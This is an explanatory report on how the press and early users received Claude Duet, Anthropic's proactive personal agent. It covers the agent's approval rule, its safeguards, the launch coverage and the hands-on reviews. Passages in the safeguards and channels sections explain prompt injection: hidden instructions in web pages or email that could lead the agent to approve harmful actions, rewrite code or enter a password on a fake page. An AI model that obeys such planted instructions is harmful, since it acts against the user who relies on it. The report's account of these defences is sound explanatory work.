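# How the press and early users received Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent

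## What Claude Duet is and who could use it

Claude Duet is a personal AI agent from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Users connect accounts such as email, a calendar or accounting software. Duet reads them, sends a short message each morning about what needs attention, carries out tasks in the background and asks for consent before certain actions. Anthropic launched it on October 21, 2026 as a research preview, an early release of unfinished software to a limited group. Subscribers in the United States could join a waitlist, but were not guaranteed an invitation. Writers without an invitation had to rely on Anthropic's description of the app and its published rules for it.

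*Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, calls Duet a "proactive agent". A chatbot answers a question and then does nothing until the user types another. An agent can do more with a single request, because it works through a task in several steps and can open files, fill in forms or use a browser, but somebody still has to start it. A proactive agent also runs without being asked, and it can write to the user first. If someone opening a café asks a chatbot about permits, it lists them. In Anthropic's own example, Duet has already built a checklist from the owner's last two openings, found that a county health permit is outstanding and filled in the form.

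Parts of this were not new in October. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, users of Claude Cowork, the company's earlier agent for office work, could schedule recurring tasks from February 2026, and from July their sessions could continue remotely after they closed their laptops. Duet adds initiative, in that it looks through the user's accounts and chooses what to raise. Anthropic bases its case for the product on this, writing in the announcement that "What makes Claude Duet so helpful is its judgment." That claim is hard for a reviewer to check, because doing so takes real, messy accounts and probably more than a day.

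### A working day

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, has the fullest example of the agent in use, a sample thread between Duet and the owner of a growing café business. The thread is marketing, so it shows how the company intends the app to behave.

The day starts with the morning brief, which has five items:

- A job candidate has another offer that expires at 6 p.m. All three finalists have interviews today, and the invitations are ready.
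- The other party to a $410,000 contract renewal has marked up the text and wants 60 days to pay. Duet has summarized the changes.
- The Chicago café opens on November 14, and its health permit needs the owner's approval and $640.
- Investors meet on Thursday at 10. Duet has rebuilt the slides with third-quarter numbers, and two of them need a look.
- Customers received 27 wrong delivery orders over the weekend, 19 of them from one location. Refunds are in draft.

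In most of these, Duet has already done the next piece of work and stopped before the step that would contact another person or spend money. The files in the sample are stamped 5:48 and 5:52 a.m., so the slides and meeting notes were finished before most owners would be awake.

After the brief, Duet checks the connected apps every few hours rather than constantly, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Duet’s Background Checks Draw on Subscribers’ Plan Limits* (2026), which relays the company's terms. In the announcement, Anthropic says that Duet "keeps tabs on" the apps through the day and sends a message only when something needs attention.

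The owner can also hand over work. In the sample, the investor folder holds 23 of the 26 documents it should. Duet offers to fetch two of the missing ones and says the third, the board minutes, needs the owner's sign-off. The owner tells it to go ahead, and the count rises to 25. When the owner complains that a slide is too busy, Duet splits it into two, showing revenue per café on one and margin per café on the other. Anthropic also lists much bigger jobs, such as sales forecasts, dashboards that draw on dozens of tools, and working web apps.

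Duet works on a virtual machine, a rented computer in the cloud with its own browser, rather than on the user's phone, so it can continue after the user closes the app or switches the device off, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026). The user can follow its progress in a task list and send new instructions while it works.

Duet then shows the owner a $640 payment request for the permit, with the purpose of the fee and a notice that the request expires in eight minutes. The owner approves it through Link, a payment service, and Duet reports that it has paid and has asked the county for an inspection on November 6 or 7. Later, the owner tells Duet to send the slides to an investor. Duet drafts the email and asks whether to send it from the owner's address.

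### Who could get in, and on what terms

At launch, Duet was available only to Claude Pro and Max subscribers in the United States, who had to join a waitlist. Anthropic sent invitations in waves and gave no date for wider access. Ten days after launch, Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* (Bonifacic, 2026) still directed readers to the waitlist. Those invited could use Duet in a separate iPhone or Android app or on the claude.ai website.

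Anthropic did not offer Duet on its Team and Enterprise plans, which it sells to organizations. This is a little odd because the company says it built Duet for professionals and small business owners with more to do than they can track, and a small firm that already bought Claude through a Team plan could not use Duet on that plan.

Claude Duet had no extra fee. The software developer Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, gave the plan prices that January as $20 a month for Pro and $100 or $200 for Max. According to an editor's note on Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), the name "Max" covered what are now two plans, Max and Ultra, until October 30, 2026. If Duet's launch terms used the name in that sense, they included both plans.

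Duet instead counts toward the amount of Claude use that a subscription allows, which also covers the user's ordinary conversations with Claude. Every periodic check uses some of this allowance, even on a day when the user asks for nothing, and a long assignment uses more because it takes more steps. Anthropic says that more frequent checks would use up the allowance faster. Duet's work therefore leaves less for conversation, a trade-off that some critics later took up.

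Duet runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on September 22, a month before Duet. Anthropic says the model matches Claude Fable 5.1, one of its most advanced models at the time, on most work and costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. The lower cost presumably matters because Duet goes through people's inboxes several times a day for a flat subscription fee.

Duet can work with more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, which are links to outside services and add-ons for particular jobs. They include Gmail, Slack, the accounting program QuickBooks, the payroll service Gusto and the shop software Shopify. For people who already use Claude, Duet carries over the apps, skills and memory from their existing account. According to *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026), disconnecting an app cuts off new access for both Claude and Duet,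 but anything Duet has already stored in memory from that app remains until the user resets the memory.

Anthropic can turn a research preview into a finished product fairly quickly. Cowork went to Max subscribers as a preview on January 12, 2026, and to Pro subscribers four days later. It became generally available on April 9.

Duet also had rivals from the start. *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* (Bonifacic, 2026) and *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI’s personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) both compare it with the personal agents of two larger competitors: Muse, from Meta, the owner of Facebook, and Dots, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The day after Anthropic opened its waitlist, a Fortune headline cited Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that over 10 million people had already used Muse.

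### The approval rule

An agent that can read someone's email and pay their bills can do real damage. Anthropic's main safeguard is the approval rule, which requires Duet to show the user what it is about to do and wait for consent before certain actions. EconoTimes's report on the company's terms lists four kinds of action that need approval and two that Duet may not take at all.

| Action | Rule |
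| --- | --- |
| Sending a message | Needs approval |
| Making a payment | Needs approval |
| Signing a document | Needs approval |
| Deleting content | Needs approval |
| Trading securities | Blocked, even with approval |
| Moving money between accounts | Blocked, even with approval |

So Duet may pay the county $640 if the owner agrees, but it may not move $640 from the owner's checking account to savings. Pogorelec, who wrote about Anthropic's separate, longer safety article, reports a third ban, on getting into someone else's account.

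The approval request shows the proposed action, where it is going and what it contains, including the recipients of a message. A separate automated check, run outside the model doing the task, also assesses whether each action matches what the user wanted. This separation guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or an email. If the model doing the task were the only judge of its own actions, instructions that fooled it could also lead it to approve the harmful action. For the same reason, Anthropic keeps the approval request out of the agent's reach, so that nothing Duet reads can make it give approval on the user's behalf.

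The rule's scope is less clear than it looks in the table. EconoTimes lists "sending a message" without qualification, while Pogorelec writes of "potentially sensitive messages". Anthropic's sample thread would fit the narrower wording. In it, Duet asks before emailing the investor but reports that it has already asked the county for an inspection date, and the thread shows no separate approval for that request, though perhaps the date was part of the permit form. Pogorelec also reports that payments and creating new accounts require approval every time, which implies that for some other actions one approval can cover later ones. Background work follows the same rules as work the user has asked for.

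Anthropic instructs Duet never to share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government ID numbers, even if the user asks it to. Duet may share health and financial details with explicit consent, and a user's instruction to send them can count as consent. A separate program, called a classifier, checks outgoing messages and browser uploads for private information. If the classifier blocks a message, Duet can remove the sensitive part and submit a new version for approval.

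Duet does not see passwords. The user types them into a form in the Claude app, which encrypts them and passes them straight to the cloud browser.

Anthropic concedes that the rule has a drawback, because too many requests "teach people to tap through them". It expects to keep adjusting how often Duet asks.

### The weaknesses Anthropic announced

Anthropic was fairly open about what might go wrong, and its list gives a baseline for the reviews because a fault the company predicted is less newsworthy than one it didn't.

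Some of the warnings concern security. Anthropic says that its safeguards against hidden instructions are not perfect, and that its classifier may miss sensitive information or block harmless messages. Its own testers and an outside firm attacked the system before launch, but attackers could still imitate the password form. Users could read Duet's task list and judge the result, but they could not yet watch its browser or take control of it to stop a wrong click.

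The other warnings concern Duet's judgment, which Anthropic was selling. Duet may misunderstand a conversation or misjudge how urgent something is. Even when it works as designed, it checks the accounts only every few hours, so something urgent can arrive just after one check and go unseen until the next. Suppose the job candidate in the sample brief writes at 1 p.m. that the rival employer now wants an answer by 3. If Duet last checked at noon and checks again at 4, the owner hears about it an hour too late.

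Some of these faults are easier to catch than others. When Duet misreads a conversation, the mistake will often appear in a draft, where the user can see and correct it. But if it ranks an urgent email as unimportant, the user sees no sign that anything urgent came in. To find such misses, a reviewer would have to keep reading the inbox themselves until an urgent email arrived, which is largely the work Duet is meant to take over.

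## Launch reports and the examples Anthropic supplied

Three technology sites published articles about Duet on October 21: iPhone in Canada at 4:28 p.m. Eastern time, 9to5Google at 4:45 and Engadget at 5:03. Duet sends its brief in the morning, so anyone who first got the app that afternoon could not yet have seen one. Much of the coverage in the first three days consisted of launch reports, which are news articles based on Anthropic's announcement in which the writers don't mention using Duet. These reports are good evidence of what the company promised and how journalists understood it, but not of whether Duet picks the right emails.

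### The race with Meta and OpenAI

Anthropic's announcement opened with the overloaded professional, but most headlines focused on Duet's competitors. At Engadget, Bonifacic called Duet Anthropic's "answer" to Muse and Dots. Schoon (2026) used the same word in *Claude Duet is Anthropic’s proactive AI agent answer to Muse* at 9to5Google, as did Mangalam (2026) in *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet, its answer to AI agents like Dots* at Digital Trends. Quintet (2026) added Grok Bot to the list of rivals in *Claude Duet Is Anthropic's Answer to Muse, Grok Bot and OpenAI Dots* at iPhone in Canada. The next day, International Business Times published *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet To Challenge OpenAI And Meta* (2026), and Slashdot published *Anthropic Takes On Muse With Claude Duet* (2026).

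Meta launched Muse on September 8 and OpenAI followed with Dots on September 29, so Duet was the third personal AI agent to launch in about six weeks. CBS News reported in the second paragraph of *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* that both rivals were already popular with consumers.

Shao, at Fortune, suggests that the launch "may be partly defensive", a way to stop Pro and Max subscribers from going elsewhere. Shao reasons that a personal assistant gathers information from someone's email, calendar and other apps and remembers their preferences, so it could become the first place they turn when they need something done. Without one, Anthropic might lose those daily requests to Meta or OpenAI, even from people who prefer Claude.

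Shao also explains that Zuckerberg's figure of 10 million Muse users covers people in the United States and Canada who had set up an agent, and that about a quarter of them used the service on any given day. In April, Shao writes, Anthropic had more than 1,000 business customers each spending over $1 million a year, double the number two months earlier. Duet offers some of the same administrative help to individual subscribers.

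Shao compares the three agents by launch date and popularity, but does not test them on the same task. The comparison is useful for understanding the market, but of little use for judging the product. Even if Muse had 100 million users, that would not show how well Duet ranks an inbox.

The race also makes the agents look more alike than they are. Pearl (2026), in the Gizmodo article *Anthropic's New Agent Has No Cute Mascot*, paid more attention to the intended customers. As Pearl sees it, Meta pitches Muse to people in their early twenties who struggle with the chores of adult life, while Dots and Duet are for professionals. Dots has a line of cartoon mascots and Muse has a furry creature, but Duet's logo is a scribble. Pearl calls Duet the Arch Deluxe of AI agents, after the hamburger that McDonald's spent heavily to market to adults in 1996, without success.

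### What the reports passed on and left out

*Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026), published on the business technology site SiliconANGLE, does not discuss the race or mention Meta or OpenAI. Dotson compares Duet to a secretary. The user can message it by text or voice, the whole history stays in one thread, and Duet returns finished work as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck for review.

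The table compares the articles by Shao, Dotson and Pearl, none of whom reports having used Duet. The fourth row covers a passage that Slashdot, a site where readers discuss technology news, quoted from a report by The Verge.

| Report | Name for Duet | What it put first | Stated weaknesses it passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shao, Fortune | AI assistant | The race with Meta and OpenAI | Shared usage limits, checks only every few hours |
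| Dotson, SiliconANGLE | Proactive AI agent | Help for professionals and small businesses | Misread threads, misjudged urgency, personal errands, no view of the browser |
| Pearl, Gizmodo | Agentic platform | The waitlist and the missing mascot | Misread threads, misjudged urgency |
| The Verge, quoted by Slashdot | AI agent | Competition with Muse and Dots | Misread threads, misjudged urgency, personal errands |

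Launch reports generally repeated Anthropic's warnings about Duet's judgment. International Business Times repeated one in its summary line, that the assistant could make mistakes about which tasks deserve attention. Shao left the warnings out but noted that Anthropic had not disclosed what it would charge for Duet after the preview.

The security warnings got less coverage. Shao, Dotson and Pearl all omitted Anthropic's admission that its defenses against hidden instructions are imperfect, perhaps because the company put its fuller account of safety in a separate article, which Pogorelec covered. Pearl did point out that 6,000 connectors mean a great many services holding personal and financial data. Anthropic had also announced that Duet would soon be able, with permission, to sign in to websites using logins saved in the password manager 1Password, and Pearl advised readers to "take your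 time with that one."

Readers also got different impressions of who could use the app. Pearl said in the headline that readers probably couldn't try it yet, and Schoon made much the same point in the first sentence. Dotson wrote that Duet "is available" to Pro and Max subscribers on the web, iPhone and Android. Dotson called it a research preview but didn't mention the waitlist or the restriction to the United States, so a subscriber in Germany who read only that article could have thought they were able to use the app.

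The headline of Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's Claude Duet AI agent can manage your work* continues "across thousands of connected apps". The number presumably comes from Anthropic's count of 6,000 connectors and plugins. That count doesn't show whether Duet does anything useful in each app, and nobody could have tried more than a small fraction of them in the two days between the launch and the article.

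### Details that changed in the retelling

Dotson's article contains three misreadings of the announcement. A writer with no other source has no way to notice such mistakes.

The first is grammatical. Anthropic wrote that Duet keeps tabs on the connected apps and "messages you only when something needs your attention". Dotson wrote that it will "keep tabs on messages only when something needs attention", which turns the verb "messages" into a noun and changes what the product does. Anthropic describes an agent that looks through everything and seldom interrupts. Dotson's agent would start reading messages only once something was already urgent, which makes no sense, because it has to read them to find out whether anything is urgent.

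Dotson also confuses three separate safeguards: the automated check on Duet's actions, the classifier for private information and the user's own approval. Dotson describes a single classifier that approves actions by checking for leaks and asking the user. The difference matters because when checks are separate, one can catch what another misses.

The third slip concerns personal errands, such as booking tickets. The Verge quoted Anthropic as saying that Duet is not "as strong" at these, while Dotson wrote in SiliconANGLE that they "won't be treated as urgently". The Verge's wording suggests that Duet may have trouble getting the tickets, whereas Dotson's suggests that it will get them late. The Verge's version is probably right, since it uses Anthropic's own words.

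Pearl read the announcement with more suspicion, and I think it is fair to call the results mixed.

Anthropic wrote that it designed Duet "around" Opus 5.5, which, as Pearl noted, does not mean Duet uses only that model. The phrase "Powered by Opus 5.5" on Anthropic's product page also leaves open whether Duet uses others. Pearl was less fair in writing that the safety section mostly repeats the measures already in Claude and Claude Code. Four of the five safeguards Anthropic listed do come from its earlier products and research, but the company also announced a new classifier for sensitive information, which The Verge singled out.

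### Mya's flight and other examples

Anthropic's announcement included short accounts of people using Duet. Pearl quotes one about a tester named Mya, introducing it as an example of how testers "supposedly" use the app. In the account, Duet saw an upcoming call with a potential client on Mya's calendar and prepared a brief for it. It also noticed that the call fell right before her flight, and offered to move it. Mya said she hadn't realized.

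If it happened exactly as told, this one case is enough to show that Duet can put two calendar entries together and raise a problem the user has not asked about.

Mya's story doesn't show how often Duet catches such clashes, though. Suppose 1,000 testers each had one clash in a month and Duet caught one in twenty. Fifty people would have a story like Mya's, 950 would have heard nothing, and Anthropic would need only one of the fifty for its announcement. Anthropic could have used the same story if Duet had caught nineteen in twenty. To tell these cases apart, a reader would need to know how many clashes there were, how many Duet missed, and how often it raised a false alarm.

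A clash between a call and a flight is also one of the easier problems to spot, since both have set times. Recognizing that a polite email comes from a client who is about to take their business elsewhere is harder, and Mya's story doesn't show whether Duet can do it.

Dotson reports two examples from inside Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who works on the company's programming agent, Claude Code, talks through his to-do list with Duet on walks, which saves him time at his desk. Karan Ahuja, who leads the Duet team, uses it to schedule interviews with users and to ship code, and the whole team uses it to help build the product.

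These examples are some evidence that Duet is useful, because busy engineers would probably drop a tool that wasted their time. But Cherny and Ahuja work for the company that sells it, and Ahuja can have a fault fixed when it gets in the way. Their work also differs from that of Anthropic's intended customers, who according to Shao include people who manage invoices, payroll and customer follow-ups. Duet's success in helping a software team ship code is weak evidence that it will chase the right unpaid invoice for a business owner.

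The café thread on the product page is even weaker evidence, because it is a demonstration rather than a user's report. Duet tells the owner that the opening checklist for the Chicago café has 41 items, of which 33 are done or on track, seven are under watch and one needs the owner that day. Anthropic wrote both the problem and the answer, so the thread can't show whether Duet would miss urgent items among the other 40 on a real owner's list.

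Even in the demonstration, Duet's judgment is open to argument. The espresso machine's installation has slipped to November 10, four days before the café opens. Duet mentions the delay, calls it "tight" and keeps watching. Some owners would be happy with that, and others would want to call the supplier that morning. Good judgment depends partly on the owner, which is another reason one chosen example can't establish that Duet has it.

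### Many articles, one announcement

Anthropic warned that Duet "still might misread a thread or miscalibrate what's urgent". The Verge and Pearl quoted the warning, Slashdot quoted it from The Verge, and Dotson repeated it almost word for word. *What Claude Duet means for your workday* (Owen, 2026) is an explainer based on The Verge's report. Under the label "The verdict", it advises readers to start with low-stakes tasks and keep checking what Duet treats as urgent. The advice is sensible, and Owen is open about where the information came from. But all five pieces gave the same warning, and Anthropic was its only source.

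Readers can easily mistake this kind of repetition for confirmation. Suppose Duet is mediocre at judging urgency, and a reviewer who tries it for a few days has a one-in-five chance of seeing it do well and praising it. Three reviewers working separately would all praise it only once in 125 times, so three good reviews would be strong evidence that Duet is better than mediocre. If two of them just repeat the first, the chance of three good reviews is still one in five, and the extra two add no evidence. A company's announcement is weak evidence even before anyone repeats it, because a company will praise its product whether or not it works well.

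Anthropic's admissions about Duet are more credible than its praise, because the company has little reason to invent faults. But readers can't tell from them how often Duet misreads a thread, or whether it has other faults that Anthropic left out or hadn't found.

On the evening of the launch, The Stochastic Parrot published a machine-written comparison of 15 outlets. *Every's "Always-on" Claude Duet Label Meets a Metered Every-Few-Hours Interval* (2026) reported that the coverage agreed on Duet's features and differed in emphasis. Writers working from the same announcement would agree on the features whether or not the features worked.

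Some launch reports drew on other sources. Shao took the figures for Muse from Meta's earnings call and noted that Anthropic had acknowledged in April that rapid growth was straining its infrastructure. Shao suggested that a shortage of computing power could slow the admission of Duet users, though Anthropic has not linked the waitlist to a shortage. These facts help explain the launch, but they too come from companies describing their own businesses, and none concerns how well Duet works.

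## Launch-day reviews by Claire Vo and Every

On the evening of the launch, The Stochastic Parrot counted two hands-on reviews of Duet among the 15 outlets it compared. One was by Claire Vo, who runs the software company ChatPRD and hosts *How I AI*, a podcast about how people work with AI. The other came from Every, a publication that reviews AI models and also sells AI software.

Both are best read as case reports. Like Mya's story in Anthropic's announcement, they can show that something happens, but not how often.

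The Stochastic Parrot's comparison went up at 9:35 p.m. Eastern time, about five hours after the first launch reports. Anyone who got Duet only that afternoon would have had a few hours to use it and would not yet have received a morning brief. Vo probably had it earlier, because AI companies had given her early access to other products that autumn. According to her show notes, collected in *Explore every episode of the podcast How I AI*, she published her review of Opus 5.5 on the day Anthropic released the model, after using it for a week. She also tried some of OpenAI's September announcements early.

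### The ticket search

Vo's review appeared in Lenny's Newsletter under a title that begins "Claude Duet is beautiful". Marcus Schuler opened his article on Duet, at the AI news site Implicator, with a less flattering part of her review.

Vo asked Duet for tickets to a basketball game between the Golden State Warriors and the Indiana Pacers. She waited a long time and forgot about the request. The task stayed on Duet's checklist, but Duet did not remind her of it.

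The search was slow and no reminder came, and each fault makes the other worse. Suppose a person needs five minutes to find tickets and an agent needs forty. If the agent sends a message when it finishes, the user still saves time because they spent those forty minutes on something else. Without the message, they have to remember the errand and look at the checklist occasionally, which is much of the effort they wanted to hand over.

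The slowness is less surprising than the missing reminder, because Anthropic had warned that Duet was weaker at errands like this one. fig.blue's later *Duet is the future of chatbot interaction* (2026) lists speed first among its reasons for liking the app, though it refers mainly to the speed of replies. The missing reminder is harder to excuse because Anthropic promises, in the description of its product page, that Duet handles "your inbox, calendar and follow-ups" and "messages you when something needs you".

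Buying tickets also needs the user more than most errands do, because under the approval rule only the user can take the final step, however good the search is. In Anthropic's café example, the payment request expires after eight minutes. Someone who has forgotten the errand won't be waiting for that request, and good seats may go to another buyer in the meantime.

The right message depended on how far Duet's search had got. If it had found seats, Vo needed a choice of seats and a price. If a website had blocked it, she needed to know so she could buy the tickets herself. If it was still looking, a short note about the delay would have been enough. Any of these messages would have been easy to justify because Vo had asked for the tickets. Duet did not have to guess whether they mattered to her, as it does with a stranger's email.

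Schuler's article opens with this episode, so a failed errand is the first thing his readers learn about Duet. It is a good opening, since most people have forgotten something while waiting for it, but it describes only one errand, and retelling it doesn't add a second test. If Duet left users waiting on one errand in ten, a reviewer who gave it ten errands would have about a 65% chance of seeing the fault at least once. At one errand in fifty, the chance would still be about 18%. Vo's experience is consistent with either rate, though users would feel very differently about a product that failed them on one errand in ten than about one that failed them on one in fifty.

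Vo's case does deserve somewhat more weight than Mya's, since the company that sells Duet did not pick it out.

### What Vo was used to

Vo was already an experienced user of personal agents. According to Lenny's Newsletter's *Listen*, an audio guide by Vo, she had gone from public skeptic of OpenClaw to running nine agents on it. OpenClaw is software that lets users build a personal agent and message it through ordinary chat apps. Her agents managed her businesses, wrote code, closed sales deals and made sure she got to her children's basketball games on time.

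That last job is close to what Duet failed to do. Vo's agents already get her to a basketball game, so she will notice when a new one drops a basketball errand. Someone who has always handled such things alone might be pleased just to have the checklist. The comparison can also be unfair to Duet. Vo could divide the work among agents built for her own life, and Lenny's Newsletter lists "why multiple specialized agents beat one general-purpose agent" among the lessons of her OpenClaw episode. Duet is sold as one assistant for everything, so a reviewer who prefers specialized agents has a reason to doubt its design before opening the app.

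Vo's experience could also make her more forgiving. The same episode covered browser limitations, memory problems and workarounds, so she knew that agents often struggle on websites, while a beginner might think a stalled search meant the product was broken.

The nine agents may no longer have been Vo's point of comparison in October. In her notes for her September 16 review of Muse, she called OpenClaw her "previous" personal agent setup, and Muse may have been the more important comparison by October. After testing Muse for a few hours, she called it the best-designed personal agent she had tried. It managed her family calendar and produced a family newsletter in one attempt, which Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had never quite done for her. She also liked its activity feed, which shows each step the agent takes.

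Vo tried Muse on two purchases. Shopping for a pair of New Balance shoes was "not great", but buying IMAX tickets for *The Odyssey* went "much better". She had therefore seen a rival handle a ticket purchase fairly well five weeks before Duet's launch, so it's easy to see why the Warriors search would disappoint her. But the Warriors search was a harder task. A cinema has set prices and a handful of showings, while tickets for a professional basketball game sell on several sites at prices that change by the hour. To compare the agents properly, Vo would have had to ask both to find the same seats on the same day.

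Vo already thought well of Opus 5.5, the model behind Duet. She had stopped using Claude for months because she found it rambling and preachy, but in September she announced that she had returned because of Opus 5.5. In a blind comparison, she thought it might be the strongest model overall, especially for long-running agents. If she was right, the lack of a reminder may have had more to do with the app and its rules for sending messages than with the model's ability to carry out a long task, though one errand isn't enough to tell.

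Vo's months away from Claude may also have put Duet at a disadvantage, because it carries over the memory in a user's existing Claude account. She did most of her daily work in Codex for much of 2026, so Duet may have started with older or less complete information about her than it would have had about a regular Claude user.

### Every and its own agents

Every's review called Duet "always-on" in its headline. Other outlets used different labels, which The Stochastic Parrot listed together. Reuters called Duet an "AI agent app", and the Korean outlet DigitalToday called it "self-starting". That differs from "always-on", because an agent could run day and night without ever starting work on its own. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), published three weeks later, uses "always-on" for agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act, though critics questioned how well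 the term suits an app that checks accounts every few hours.

Every's staff knew this kind of software well. In the *Transcript* of an Every podcast episode, the speakers describe what happened when everyone at the company had their own OpenClaw agent. One of them explains that such an agent changes itself in response to conversations with its owner and comes to reflect that person. Colleagues then trust it with the kind of work its owner is known for. A newly installed Duet has not had time to adapt in this way, so when a reviewer compares it with an agent that has been adapting for months, some of the difference comes from how long each has been in use.

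Every also has a financial interest in personal agents. It offers Plus One, a ready-made OpenClaw agent that Every says is meant to be a "capable AI coworker right away", without the teaching that a plain OpenClaw agent needs. One of these agents, Margot, took the transcript of a company event through a staff writer's whole process, from first draft to style review. Plus One and Duet compete for some of the same customers. It's hard to say how that would bias a review, because Every could gain either from finding fault with a rival or from more people wanting personal agents.

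Every has criticized Anthropic before. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, interviewed Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, about its "vibe checks", the name Every gives its reviews of new models. Newton called its review of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 "fairly critical" and asked how it had affected relations with the company. That review is some evidence that Every will criticize a company whose new products it wants to test.

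Vo also had a connection to Every. She taught at its first OpenClaw Camp, where, by Every's account, she and three other instructors showed 500 subscribers how to set up a personal agent. In its beginner's guide, Every writes that such an agent "acts without being asked". The reviewers used Duet separately, but both had learned what to expect from an agent by using OpenClaw. If both found Duet too quiet, that shared experience may be part of the reason, and people who had never used OpenClaw might have judged Duet by a different standard.

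### Does a proactive agent have to speak first?

According to The Stochastic Parrot, both hands-on reviews raise the question of whether an agent must nudge the user to count as proactive. The answer depends on which of three abilities "proactive" refers to.

An agent can keep working on an assigned task after the user has turned to something else. It can tell the user that the task is finished, stuck or late. It can also raise something the user never mentioned. The cases described so far test some of these abilities more than others.

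| Case | Assigned work | Reporting back | Raising a new matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vo's ticket search | Slow | No reminder | Not tested |
| Mya's flight, from Anthropic's announcement | Not tested | Not tested | Duet pointed out the clash |
| The café thread, written by Anthropic | Duet fetches missing documents | Duet confirms the permit payment | Duet lists 27 wrong delivery orders |

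An agent that raises new matters is clearly proactive. Doing assigned work does not make an agent proactive in any useful sense, since Anthropic's Cowork could already do that and Anthropic presents Duet as something more. The cases in the middle of the table are open to argument, because Vo had asked for tickets but not for a reminder.

Although nobody requested the reminder, Duet's failure to send it seems more like a failure to finish the errand than a failure to be proactive. A person who asks a colleague to find tickets expects to hear back without having to add "and tell me when you have them". Every's guide advises new users to "delegate, don't search", and delegation only works if they can expect the same of Duet. On this reading, the ticket search counts against Duet's reliability as an assistant, but is little evidence of whether it can spot a problem that its user has missed.

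There is also a decent case for a quiet agent. Each message takes some of the user's attention, and Anthropic promised that Duet would interrupt only when something needed it, so Duet should stay silent on an afternoon when nothing urgent happens. An agent that prepared the right documents overnight and listed them in the morning brief would have shown initiative without messaging the user during the day.

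It is much easier to test whether Duet reports back than whether it stays silent at the right times, because the reviewer knows what they asked for and can see whether Duet reported back. Ten errands in one afternoon would give a rough idea of how often Duet leaves its user waiting, and anyone could run the same test on Muse or Dots. Testing how well Duet raises new matters would take weeks, so neither reviewer could have done it by the evening of October 21 unless Anthropic had given them access long before.

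## Accounts by users in the weeks after launch

Eight days after the launch, a developer named Nathan wrote on his blog, fig.blue, that Duet was already replacing most of the ways he worked with AI. He had put serious effort into Muse, Dots and NanoClaw, a lightweight alternative to OpenClaw, but Duet was the first assistant of this kind he found more useful than tedious. He has no affiliation with Anthropic and says he "really didn't want to like Duet", because it annoys him when the company does things better than its competitors.

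Nathan doesn't say how he got access or how long he had used the app. If he came in through the waitlist, he had used it for at most eight days. Some of his praise is also a prediction that would take more than a week to test. He suspects that he will lose track of fewer conversations with Duet.

He seems to have used Duet mainly for programming. He writes about repositories, where programmers store a project's code online, and never mentions the morning brief, email or a calendar. So he doesn't report on the judgment Anthropic was selling, such as whether Duet raises the right emails. He likes Duet as a place to organize work he has assigned himself.

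### Channels

People who use several agents for programming soon find them hard to manage. Each job gets its own chat session with its own history, and the sessions pile up under names that no longer describe them. Nathan complains that some agent is always waiting for him to decide something, and he is sure that one of them did brilliant work on a machine he will never look at again.

Anthropic's solution is channels, which are separate threads for each subject, much like channels in Slack. Duet can create and manage channels itself, so the user doesn't have to name and sort the sessions. Nathan uses a keyboard shortcut to see the list of channels and switch between them. Channels can also refer to each other, which helps Duet keep each piece of work in the right one.

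*I can't try Claude Duet yet, so I'm building my own* (Vonk, 2026) describes Duet as having a main thread and channels by topic, all of which share the same memory. Dotson's statement at launch that the whole history stays in one thread was therefore incomplete. Vonk could not get access to Duet in the Netherlands and studied its design to imitate it.

Nathan cares most about how this arrangement divides up access. He describes three levels, each with a narrower view than the one above it.

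| Level | What it sees | What it can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top level | All the user's projects, in outline | Nothing low-level, such as code |
| Channel | One subject | The few repositories the user has added |
| Sub-thread | One task | A sandbox, which is an isolated workspace for code |

A request to fix an online shop's checkout page might start at the top level. Duet would pass it to the shop's channel, and a sub-thread would edit the code in a sandbox. If the sub-thread broke something, the damage should stay inside the shop's project. If the top level followed hidden instructions in a web page, it could not rewrite the code directly, though it could presumably still ask a channel to do so.

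Nathan says he doesn't worry that a channel will mix in work from his other projects. That seems a little too confident, given the shared memory that Vonk describes. A channel's limits control which code Duet can open there, but perhaps not what it remembers from elsewhere. A programmer with two hobby projects won't care, but a consultant with two rival clients would want to know whether something Duet learned in one client's channel could turn up in the other's.

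Instead of separate channels, Vonk would like a single conversation for AI news, wine and new ideas, with an assistant that remembers yesterday's questions and sorts out the work from there. Duet also has a main thread, so a user could presumably stay there and ignore the channels.

Nathan ran into two faults. Some threads kept running without appearing on his screen, and an agent that should have had access to a repository sometimes didn't get it. He guesses that the agent started work before its access came through, a timing error that programmers call a race condition.

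The access fault is a nuisance but fairly safe, because Duet can't break code it can't open. The invisible threads are worse. They presumably use up the subscription's allowance without the user knowing, and they bring back the problem that channels should solve. Vo got no reminder about her tickets, while Nathan's threads were running but he couldn't see them. These are different bugs, if Vo's case was a bug at all. Still, two people working separately lost track of something Duet was doing in the background, so this looks like a weak spot in the product.

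### Passwords and polite browsing

Nathan dislikes that assistant apps do little until the user gives them passwords. Duet has never asked him for one, and it discourages him from offering. Where possible, it uses the connectors Claude already has. He thinks that, at most, it might let a user log in for it through a Chrome session.

He contrasts this with Muse, which keeps passwords in a store that the agent can't read. He objects that the agent could still enter a password into something untrustworthy. That is a good point, because hiding a password from the model stops the model from repeating it, but the agent could still enter it on a fake website.

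Duet may partly share this problem. If its cloud browser opened a convincing copy of a bank's page, a password typed into Duet's form would presumably go to the fake page. But the user has to type the password and might notice the fake. Anthropic's planned link to the password manager 1Password would bring Duet closer to Muse's approach, so this part of Nathan's praise may no longer apply once the link is added.

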